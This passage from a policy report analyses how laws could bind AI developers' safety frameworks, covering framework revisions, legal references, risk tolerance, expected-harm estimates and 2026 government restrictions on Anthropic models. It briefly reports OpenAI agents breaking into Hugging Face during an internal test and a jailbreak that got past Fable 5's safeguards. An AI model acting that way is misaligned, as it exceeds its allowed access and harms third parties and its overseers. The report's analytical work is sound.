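| Duties that cost early declarers $50 million a month instead of $200 million | $80 million | 40% | More than $200 million |

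A fine of 3% of annual turnover would be enough for any company with a turnover above about $6.7 billion if all four measures were used, but only for those above about $267 billion if the penalty were used alone.

The 40% chance of a sanction would be especially hard to achieve for automated AI R&D. When a company sells a model, thousands of customers may discover what it can do. But if the company uses the model only for its own research, the government will probably learn about a missed threshold only through its examiners or an employee who speaks up.

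## What happens to state duties when a company rewrites its framework?

If a law requires a developer to follow its own framework, the developer can usually change its legal duty by rewriting the framework. California and New York require large developers to publish and justify any material modification within 30 days, but no official can block the change.

### What companies have changed

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Anthropic calls its ordinary set of protections ASL-2 and its stronger set ASL-3. It had reserved the name ASL-4 for a further set, including security against state-backed thieves.

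| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model that needs stronger security | Pause until ASL-3 security is in place | No general duty to pause |
| Threshold for AI research | Full automation of an entry-level researcher's work, with a second threshold for dramatic acceleration | One threshold: two years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year |
| Security at dramatic acceleration | ASL-4 at minimum | Comparable security only as an industry recommendation |
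| Cyberattacks | Continuing assessment, no threshold | Not listed |
| Notice to the US government | When a model needs more than ASL-2 protection | No commitment |
| Publishing changes to the policy | Before they take effect | On or before the day they take effect |

A footnote to Anthropic's old pledge to pause let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was passing one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, though the pledge is often called unconditional. GovAI points out that the 2023 version had allowed such an exception only in an "extreme emergency".

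The missing notice commitment is one of the most important changes for governments. A state that had relied on that commitment instead of passing a law would have lost confidential notice, the first step in its response, without repealing anything.

Anthropic justified the rewrite partly by what it had learned about testing. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but stronger models were available before the trial ended. It also argued that one company acting alone achieves little, and that the hardest safeguards might be impossible without collective action. It cited RAND's view that SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, is "currently not possible".

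The blogger thezvi says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite abandons a commitment not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. GovAI's researchers had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, but they still think dropping the pledge makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

On 10 February, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached the entry-level researcher threshold, and 14 days later it replaced that threshold with a much higher one. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to treat a model as over the threshold if it couldn't show otherwise, so the next model might have triggered the old duties. But the rewrite probably saved Anthropic little effort, because its ASL-3 security and its published reports on the risk that its models would sabotage its work already covered much of what the old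 threshold required.

Anthropic made a smaller revision even closer to a threshold when it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning anyone who had access to the systems that process model weights or could request it. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeated its filters than from theft by an employee. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic adopted it just as the stricter standard was about to apply.

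Other revisions corrected rules that had worked badly. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months because the short deadline had led staff to rush. The same revision changed a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a checkpoint for further testing, because Anthropic no longer believed this ability required ASL-3 protection at the level the threshold described.

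OpenAI's April 2025 revision removed persuasion from the dangers that its Preparedness Framework tracks. OpenAI said it would manage persuasion through its usage rules and instructions for model behaviour instead. The revision also cut the number of risk levels from four to two and moved some abilities, including long-range autonomy, into "research categories", which have no thresholds that trigger safeguards. Long-range autonomy later became central to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI has been working on another rewrite since the Hugging Face break-in.

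Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves. Version 2.0, from February 2025, dropped that threshold but added recommended security levels and a section on deceptive models. Version 3.0 added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking the closely related danger of persuasion. A law that adopted both frameworks would have lost a duty when OpenAI made its change and gained a similar one when Google made its own.

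### Which document does the law bind?

Anthropic's February rewrite may not have changed its duties under SB 53. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), the company published a separate plan for complying with the law in December 2025, and that plan covers cyberattacks, nuclear risks, biological threats and loss of control. Anthropic therefore still had a published plan for cyberattacks after it removed them from the Responsible Scaling Policy.

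But the same separation weakens the state's claim to enforce the rest of the policy. SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. To enforce that pledge, California would first have had to show that the Responsible Scaling Policy was part of Anthropic's legal framework, even though Anthropic calls it voluntary and handles legal requirements in other documents. A statute could settle this by covering every published commitment on catastrophic risk, whatever the company calls the document.

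### Fixed and moving references

A law can refer to an outside document in two ways. A **fixed reference** adopts a particular dated version, and later changes have no legal effect until the government adopts them. A **moving reference** adopts the document along with any changes its author later makes. SB 53 works like a moving reference, because the developer is expected to update its framework and comply with the updated version.

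Suppose a law requires a developer to admit government examiners when its model reaches the developer's own threshold for automated AI R&D. On 1 January, Aspen, an invented developer, publishes a framework that sets the threshold at 60 out of 100 research tasks. On 1 June, its best model completes 57 of them, and the number is rising by three a week. That day, Aspen raises the threshold to 75. Its model reaches 60 on 8 June and 75 on 13 July.

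The examiners arrive five weeks later under a moving reference than under the January version. If Aspen also has 30 days to publish the change, the public may not learn of it until 1 July, 23 days after the model reached the old threshold.

Now suppose Aspen has a good reason for its revision. It discovers that the answers to 20 of the tasks had leaked into the model's training data, so it removes those tasks and sets the threshold at 48 of the remaining 80, still 60%. On 8 June the model completes 60 of the original tasks, including all 20 leaked ones. Only 40 of these count under the new test, so the model is below the new threshold. Under a fixed reference, the examiners would still go in.

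| Aspen's change on 1 June | Law adopts the framework "as amended" | Law adopts the January version |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the threshold to 75 tasks | Duty starts on 13 July | Duty starts on 8 June |
| Removes the leaked tasks | No duty on 8 June | Duty starts on 8 June, because of an inflated score |
| Lowers the threshold to 50 tasks | Duty starts on 1 June | Duty starts on 8 June |

A fixed reference blocks the evasion in the first row, but it also excludes the honest correction in the second and the stricter promise in the third. A law could avoid most of these problems by making stricter changes binding at once and looser ones binding only after an official approves them. The official could quickly approve the removal of the leaked tasks and refuse the increase to 75.

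When American federal agencies write a private body's standard into a regulation, they generally have to cite a specific edition, and the regulation covers only the edition that the government approved. These references can become badly outdated. The federal workplace safety agency adopted many industry standards in the early 1970s, and decades later some of its rules still cited editions from the 1960s.

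A law that refers to one fixed version of a frontier AI developer's framework would quickly become outdated. Five of the nine versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and the company worded its threshold for AI research differently in three of them. A law that used the February wording would have preserved an ambiguity that Anthropic removed less than six weeks later. A law that referred to the current version would have included the correction, but also any change Anthropic made to suit itself.

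### What the existing rules require

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.law, requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material modification, it must publish the new framework and a justification "within 30 days". New York has the same deadline and also requires a justification, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

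Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory must give the AI Office access to an updated framework within five business days of confirming the update. It must also keep a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed.

| Rule | Who learns of the change? | Must they learn before it takes effect? | Can an official block it in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The public | No, up to 30 days later | No |
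| New York RAISE Act | The public | No, up to 30 days later | No |
| EU Code | The AI Office | No, up to five business days after confirmation | No, but the AI Office can act if the result breaches the AI Act |
| Anthropic's own policy | The public | On or before the effective date | No, but Anthropic's board must approve it |

Anthropic's voluntary rule is therefore stricter on timing than either American law. Under SB 53, a company could follow a new framework for a month while the public still sees the old one. A court might hold that the published version binds the company until the new one appears, but the statute doesn't clearly say so.

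A company must justify a change to its framework, but nobody has to find its reasons convincing. Aspen could write that the old threshold was "no longer informative" and meet the deadline. If internal messages showed that it wanted to keep examiners out, California could argue that the justification was a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. If Aspen instead admitted that it wanted more time, California would lose that argument, and the higher threshold would still apply.

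SB 53 doesn't define what makes a change to a framework "material". In April 2026, Anthropic said on its website that two clarifications didn't significantly change its policy, but it acknowledged in the changelog that its new wording for the AI research threshold involved "some substantive changes". A clearer statute would treat as material any change to a threshold, a required test, a safeguard or the person who makes the decision.

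### Stronger controls

**Advance notice** would give officials time to react before a change took effect. If Aspen had to wait 45 days, the June revision would take effect on 16 July, by which time its model would already have reached the old threshold. But notice alone would not stop a developer that plans ahead from getting around the rule. Aspen's model gains about 19 tasks in 45 days, so the company could file its revision when the model completes 40 tasks and have the higher threshold in place before the model reaches 60. If AI doubled the pace of progress, Aspen would have to file earlier, when the model completed about 21.

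**Regulator approval** would let an official refuse the change. Rules in two other industries limit the number of reviews by allowing some changes without prior approval. The FDA lets drug companies strengthen a warning on a label before it approves the new wording, but they generally need approval before they weaken one. A nuclear plant's operator can change its emergency plan without approval only if its own analysis shows that the plan remains equally effective. Under a similar rule for AI, Anthropic would have needed approval to drop its pledge to pause, but not to strengthen its outside review, as it did in April 2026 by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust request reviews and approve the reviewers.

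The approval rule works only if the regulator is competent and decides quickly. If each review took three months, a company might have to follow a mistaken rule for several generations of models. If the company showed that a test was broken, the regulator could allow a temporary change and require extra monitoring until it reached a final decision.

**A freeze** would stop a company from loosening its framework once a model was close to a threshold. If the freeze began 10 tasks below the threshold, Aspen couldn't have raised its threshold in June, because its model was only three tasks away. A freeze might also have stopped both of Anthropic's closely timed revisions. In the May 2025 case, Anthropic might have had to delay Claude Opus 4 or build protections against insiders, which it considered unnecessary. Unless examiners can grant an exception, a freeze blocks well-founded changes as well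 as convenient ones.

A no-backsliding rule, under which protection may not fall, would apply however far a model was from the threshold. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, includes one in its blueprint for AI legislation. The US Clean Water Act has one for pollution permits. A renewed permit generally can't allow more pollution than the old one, though there are exceptions, including for some kinds of new information.

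A drop in protection is much harder to detect in an AI framework than in a pollution permit. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause but added regular Risk Reports, which GovAI considers a valuable gain in transparency, and there is no common unit for comparing the two. The rule would be easier to enforce if it applied separately to each threshold and safeguard, so that a company couldn't use a new report to justify weaker security. A company that wanted to replace a safeguard could then ask the regulator to decide whether the new one protected equally well against the same danger.

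### Can private companies write binding law?

In the United States, a law that turns a company's rules into public duties may also face a constitutional challenge under the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits the government's power to let private parties make law for others.

The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal, together with representatives of more than half its miners, set maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Supreme Court struck this down as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it allowed some companies to regulate their unwilling competitors.

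Congress then passed a new coal law. Industry boards could propose minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this arrangement in 1940 because the commission made the final decision.

The Court applied much the same reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that subsidises phone and internet services, and a private company calculates how much the fund will need each quarter. Challengers argued that the company was in effect setting a tax. The Court upheld the system by six votes to three. The majority found that the company only advised the FCC, which could revise the company's figures and remained responsible for the result.

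As long as Aspen's framework binds only Aspen, it raises less of a problem than the coal law, which let coal companies set the hours at other companies' mines. Aspen can tighten or loosen its own duties, but it isn't regulating its competitors. This is closer to holding someone to a promise, though it may still be bad policy.

The problem would be more serious if Congress required every developer to adopt the safeguards in the leading developer's framework "as amended". The leading developer, Aspen's rival, could then write an expensive safeguard it already had into its framework and force Aspen to buy one too. It could also drop a safeguard and lower the standard for the whole industry. Referring to a fixed version of the framework would avoid much of this problem, because Congress could read the text before adopting it.

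Agency review answers the objection only if the agency has real power over the content. Congress let a private authority write safety rules for horse racing, subject to FTC approval. A federal appeals court struck the system down in 2022, partly because the FTC could check only whether the rules were consistent with the statute and couldn't reject them as bad policy. Congress then gave the FTC power to change the rules, and another appeals court upheld the revised system. A law might face the same challenge if it made a company's framework binding on other companies and let an AI office check only whether the framework covered every required heading.

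The office should also have to approve a new framework before it replaces the old one. Under the FCC's rules, the private company's figures take effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. The Supreme Court upheld that system, but requiring approval would be safer for an AI law, both legally and practically. Otherwise, an overworked office could let Aspen's higher threshold take effect without reading it.

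These cases mainly concern Congress. Challenges to state laws such as SB 53 would depend largely on state constitutions. Courts in several states have refused to let a statute automatically adopt a private body's future revisions.

### Would locking frameworks deter ambitious promises?

Preventing a company from revising its framework, like threatening it with a lawsuit, gives it a reason to promise less. Anthropic made a related argument for its proposed federal law, which would require companies to publish their safety practices but would not try to "lock in specific technical approaches" that may stop making sense. Strict promises can also distort a company's judgement. According to GovAI, Anthropic rewrote its policy in February partly because the old version gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could force a very burdensome response.

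The longer a company would be locked into a promise, the less reason it has to make one. Suppose Aspen is considering whether to promise a new safeguard that would bring it $20 million in benefits, such as more trust from customers. The safeguard has a 30% chance of proving useless and costing $10 million a month until Aspen can drop it. If an official can release Aspen from the promise in two months, the expected loss is 0.30 × $20 million = $6 million, and the promise is worth making. If the lock lasts a year, the expected loss is 0.30 × $120 million = $36 million, and Aspen should not make the promise. Aspen would break even with a lock of a little under seven months.

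Leaving companies free to rewrite their frameworks also has drawbacks. Anthropic maintained its pledge to pause for more than two years, then withdrew it before having to act on it at the higher thresholds. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better filters against biological misuse in that time. But a government that had planned its response around the pledge could no longer have relied on it when models became more dangerous.

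Anthropic now separates its commitments from a roadmap of public goals, which it can miss without breaking a promise. A law could similarly lock the safeguards that a state duty relies on and leave a company free to revise its goals. A company might then call everything a goal, so the law would have to specify which subjects need a binding commitment. The law could also let a developer try a new safeguard for a year and withdraw it on short notice, as long as it hadn't replaced one that was already binding.

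## Do companies and governments accept the same amount of risk?

Neither governments nor companies are consistently more cautious. California's SB 53 counts an incident as a catastrophe if it causes at least 51 deaths or serious injuries, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts in the thousands, which suggests that the state accepts less risk. In June 2026, the US government also cut off models that Anthropic considered safe enough to sell. But in September, several company leaders asked for a slower pace of development, and the President refused.

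### Severity

Risk tolerance is the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or government accepts without taking further action. Describing it requires choosing how severe an event must be to count, how likely it must be, and what situation to compare the model's effects with.

| | Severity | Likelihood | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material" | Ignores information that is public elsewhere, unless the other source is also an AI model |
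| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | No figure | Tools available in 2021, for its High biological threshold; rivals' conduct, for relaxing safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, v3.0 | "Severe scale", with no figure in the thresholds | "Additional expected harm", with no figure | A world without generative AI, for cyberattacks |
| Anthropic | "Catastrophic"; for its upper biological threshold, far worse than COVID-19 | No figure | Partly the risk that rivals' models already create |

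OpenAI's figures come from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which uses them to decide which kinds of danger to track. An incident that killed 500 people would count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53 but not as severe harm under OpenAI's definition. OpenAI's definition is broader in one respect, since it covers economic damage of any kind, while SB 53 counts only property losses. For example, a cyberattack that stopped a country's card payments for a week might cost $300 billion in lost business without destroying or taking any property.

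Anthropic's published wording doesn't always match the risk it has in mind. Its upper biological threshold concerns significant help with weapons that could do damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anthropic conceded in April 2026 that "many models already" gave significant help if the wording was taken at face value. It called this a very literal reading that missed the risks its policy was about, and said it would probably revise the text. A government that had copied the wording into law would have had to choose between the literal reading and Anthropic's own.

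Different definitions also mean that similar abilities have different formal consequences. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed every step in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in six. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview's better result triggered no requirements under it. Anthropic did at first restrict Mythos Preview to a handful of organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), but its policy didn't require this.

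### Likelihood

A company that looks only at the worst events can miss most of the danger. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 100 chance each year of an incident that kills 100 people, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of one that kills 1,000. The expected deaths are:

- smaller incident: 100 × 1/100 = 1 a year;
- larger incident: 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 a year.

If the company counts only incidents with at least 1,000 deaths, it ignores ten times as much expected harm as it counts.

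The company might reply that large disasters deserve extra weight because they can overwhelm hospitals or bring down a government. That is fair, but the larger incident would deserve more attention only if each death in it mattered more than ten times as much as each death in the smaller one.

SB 53 has a similar gap because it considers one incident at a time. If a model helped criminals carry out 1,000 unconnected frauds of $5 million each, the victims would lose $5 billion, but no single fraud would come near the $1 billion threshold.

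### The comparison with rivals

Suppose five companies each sell a model that would let the same criminal gang succeed. If any one of them withdrew its model, the gang would use another, so each company can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing to the risk. But compared with a world without such models, the five together account for all of the risk. OpenAI calls the risk that a single model adds "marginal risk".

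Comparing a model with its rivals also lets the accepted level of risk rise over time. If each new model is allowed to be 10% more dangerous than the best one already on sale, ten releases can raise the danger by a factor of about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰), even though each release adds only a small increase. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's 2021 tools, prevents this.

There is still a case for considering what rivals already sell when deciding whether to restrict a single model. If a dangerous ability is already on sale everywhere, forcing one company to withdraw it makes that company's customers lose out and protects almost nobody. But a government also needs to know the total risk from all models.

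### Putting a number on expected harm

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a common unit for misuse. For each kind of attack,

**expected harm = N × P × h**

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm done by each success. The harm that AI adds is the total with AI minus the total without it. For automated AI research, where no single route to harm stands out, the paper measures the speed of progress instead.

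The cyber example starts with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI's help. The researchers divided this sum among ten kinds of attack and estimated how much worse a model as capable as Mythos Preview would make each one. For stolen passwords, they assumed 80 million attempts a year, with each success causing $10,000 in harm. If AI adds 20% more attempts, and 12% of the new ones succeed, the added harm is 80 million × 0.20 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion. The added harm across all ten kinds of attack is $67.9 billion a year.

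This counts only the extra attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of the original 80 million from the assumed 10% to 12%, the added harm from stolen passwords would be $35.2 billion.

The result depends heavily on who can use the model. The last column shows how the estimates change if cybercrime costs $100 billion or $1 trillion a year instead of $500 billion:

| Who can use the model | Added harm a year | Range |
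|---|---:|---:|
| Anyone, with a copy of the weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Any customer | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Any customer, through safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The researchers compare these sums with $1 billion a year, a figure they took from SB 53, although the statute applies it to a single incident. To get below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what open public access allows. Vetting appears to achieve this because the researchers assume it keeps out nearly all amateurs. They assume it works much less well against states, which can set up front companies.

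Almost every input is the researchers' own estimate, including the effect of filters and vetting, and they warn against using the figures to decide on releases. The figures also leave out the benefits of AI that helps defenders. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from common crimes such as password theft, where defensive AI may be most useful. If defensive AI offset that entire share, $18.25 billion would remain.

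Even this remainder is uncertain, because it assumes that 60% of the added intrusions into large companies succeed, as in the simulated attack. Another calculation in the same paper gives a rate of 8.4%, which would lower the remainder to about $2.8 billion. That is still above the $1 billion line, so the finding that unrestricted public access is too risky holds even if the estimate is quite far off. The estimate for vetted customers is much less certain, because no one has measured how well the vetting works.

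The bottom row would mislead a government worried about automated research. Internal use looks almost harmless because the calculation covers only misuse by insiders, break-ins and theft of the model. It leaves out attacks that agents launch on their own, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face from an internal test, and the effect of a model that designs its successor.

### Why a company may accept more risk than the public

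Suppose Juniper, an invented developer worth $50 billion, can earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model three months early. Its customers would gain another $1 billion beyond what they pay. The early release also creates a 1% chance of a disaster that costs $400 billion.

| | Juniper | Everyone, including Juniper |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gain | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| Loss if the disaster happens | $50 billion | $400 billion |
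| Expected loss at 1% | $0.5 billion | $4 billion |
| Expected result | +$1.5 billion | −$1 billion |
| Highest acceptable chance of disaster | 4% | 0.75% |

Juniper's managers can agree with the government on every probability and still accept more than five times as much risk without being reckless, because Juniper can't lose more than it owns. A company worth more than $400 billion could pay for the whole disaster, but it would have to do so only if the victims could prove that its model caused their losses.

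Competition strengthens the temptation to release early. If Juniper expects a rival to release a similar model next week, it may conclude that waiting would barely reduce the chance of the disaster, and that it would be giving up the early sales for almost no gain in safety.

A company can also be more cautious than the public would want. If most of a model's benefits go to people who don't pay for it, such as patients protected by a hospital's better security, the developer may withhold it to avoid a small risk to its reputation. A government's tolerance for risk may also differ from the public's. Officials may value a military lead that most citizens would give up for more safety, or fear a scandal that would bother few people.

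### Executive Order 14409

The federal government chose its own threshold for dangerous hacking ability in secret. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. The process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model is above it after consulting other officials.

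The rest is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the two sides choose together. Under the order, this section cannot be read as authorising mandatory licences or approval before release.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says a May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14. Trump postponed a signing planned for 21 May because he didn't want to impede the US lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. The order's 30-day period is therefore a compromise between security and speed, and isn't based on a published estimate of how long testing takes. Even so, Ropes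 & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

Keeping a test secret has advantages. Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a public test would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. A secret test is also harder to game, because developers can't train their models on the questions or stop just below the threshold.

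But secrecy prevents investors, rivals and legislators from telling how the government's threshold compares with a company's. Suppose Juniper's framework calls for safeguards when a model scores 60 on its own hacking test. The NSA's threshold might correspond to a score of 45, in which case the government would consider Juniper's models dangerous long before Juniper acts. It might equally correspond to 80, which would make Juniper the more cautious of the two.

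Juniper can learn more by submitting models. If the NSA says that a model scoring 50 isn't covered and one scoring 58 is, the threshold probably lies between those scores. A developer that releases models often will soon have a good idea of where the threshold is, but a newcomer won't. Hickok points out that even at a participating company, staff without security clearance may not know. The order also requires no unclassified report to Congress, so outsiders can't check whether the NSA treats companies alike.

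A mandatory version would face a further problem, because the state could hardly fine Juniper for crossing a threshold it had kept secret from the company. One solution is to require Juniper to submit a model once it reaches the company's own published threshold. The classified test could then determine whether the government took stronger measures. The government could also publish the level of harm it was trying to prevent and keep only the test questions secret, as examination boards do.

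The order's threshold covers only hacking. A model that could automate AI research would qualify only if it was also good enough at hacking.

### The June restrictions

Ten days after signing a voluntary order, the administration used a compulsory power. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. According to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, both are the same underlying model, with certain safeguards lifted in Mythos 5.

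On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, access to either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time.

The letter relied on two legal powers, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

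Both grounds are open to challenge. The department had never before treated access to a model as an export, and it had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software generally wasn't one. Congress was considering a bill to give it that power, which suggests the department may not have had it already. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

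The government published no criteria for the decision. *Fable's Return and Fallout* traces the concern to Amazon researchers who had identified a cybersecurity risk in the models. Anthropic understood the problem to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* shows that the disagreement was largely about what to compare the model's risks with. Anthropic said the jailbreak technique had revealed only minor flaws that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. It argued that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. It added that no developer could prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

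The government was apparently asking whether a foreign intelligence service could obtain an unusually capable hacking tool. An agency that used one to read another country's secrets for years might do enormous damage without killing anyone or destroying property. Neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's framework clearly covers that kind of harm.

Two days before the letter, Anthropic had called for the government to be able to block models with unacceptable risks, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. But it wanted the government to do so through a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence.

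The government relaxed the controls in stages:

- **26 June.** The department let selected organisations use Mythos 5, having found that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, according to Cyber Security News (2026). It also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees for that model. Fable 5 stayed unavailable.
- **30 June.** The department withdrew the controls on both models after reassessing the risk of diversion. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to: detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity.
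- **1 July.** Anthropic restored access.

Anthropic had also added new guardrails by then. Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. No legislature wrote those commitments, but they now carry a penalty that Anthropic's own policy lacks.

OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. On 26 June, it limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had requested the limit, with no public sign of a formal order, and OpenAI had good reason to agree because Anthropic's models were switched off. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step towards wider availability within weeks, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process wasn't "quite" what the company considered optimal, Sobhan reports.

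OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted customers instead of releasing it publicly. According to the estimates in the expected-harm table, this kind of restriction cuts the added harm by a factor of more than 100. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it was again available to anyone, with filters, a kind of release the researchers considered too risky. Their estimate is for ordinary filters, though, and Anthropic says Fable 5's are substantially stronger than any earlier ones.

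### The September disagreement over pace

Three months later the two sides had swapped positions. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators regardless of what others did. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right. However, ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied a general slowdown wasn't necessary.

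By 14 September, Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 26 September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. He and six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord the same day.

The requests don't prove that the companies would tolerate less risk than the government. A chief executive can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone, as Juniper would if it expected a rival's release next week. A coordinated slowdown would also preserve the leading companies' positions. What a company gives up without a matching promise from its rivals is better evidence. Anthropic, for example, later accepted a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model.

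The President's two decisions may be more consistent than they look. In June the danger was that foreign agencies would use an American model, and in September it was that American companies would lose time to foreign ones. If the government's main concern is competition with China, it will restrict access to a model but resist slowing its development. It would then be least willing to act on automated AI research, because its policy is meant to protect faster research.

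Neither the companies' judgement nor the government's would alone have triggered a response in both June and September. In June, Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold that could have alerted the state. In September, a law that required the President to declare a danger first would have imposed nothing, however worried the developers were. A statute could let either a company's threshold or an official finding trigger the first step, a confidential notice. For an order to halt, the statute would have to specify whose estimate of the risk prevails. Otherwise, the answer could change with the President's priorities, as it did within four months in 2026.

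## What common threshold could a government use for automated AI research?

In November 2026, three leading developers were at different points in their own frameworks. Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated AI research. OpenAI released its first public model at the High level for self-improvement, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, but had not declared the Critical level. Google DeepMind had announced no finding. Yet the companies' models were close in ability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied on a widely used index of AI capabilities, behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

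If a law had required safeguards at any company that reached its own threshold, Anthropic would have had to comply. OpenAI's duty would have depended on which of its two levels the law meant, and Google's on how much acceleration counts as "substantial". The government needs a common measure if each level of its response is to apply at the same capability at every company.

### Five times the trend for three months

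*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* makes the main attempt to define a common threshold. It looks for a standard that all three companies had in effect already accepted. The floor it proposes is a model that causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

This is OpenAI's speed test for Critical, with "several months" taken to mean three. It looks much more demanding than Anthropic's doubling, but the two can produce the same amount of extra progress. If r₀ is a normal year's progress, the extra progress is:

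- double the trend for a year: (2r₀ − r₀) × 1 = r₀
- five times the trend for three months: (5r₀ − r₀) × 3/12 = r₀

Either way, the company gains one extra year of normal progress. Google's wording is compatible with both.

The two tests match only at those speeds and durations. A company that progressed at three times the trend for a year would gain two extra years of progress, twice what either test implies, yet the proposed floor would never apply to it. The floor takes effect late because the researchers wanted a minimum that every company should be willing to accept. A government could instead measure the extra progress directly and act once a company gains an extra year's worth within any 12 months. A company would reach that threshold after 12 months at double the trend, six months at triple or three months at five times.

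### The procedure

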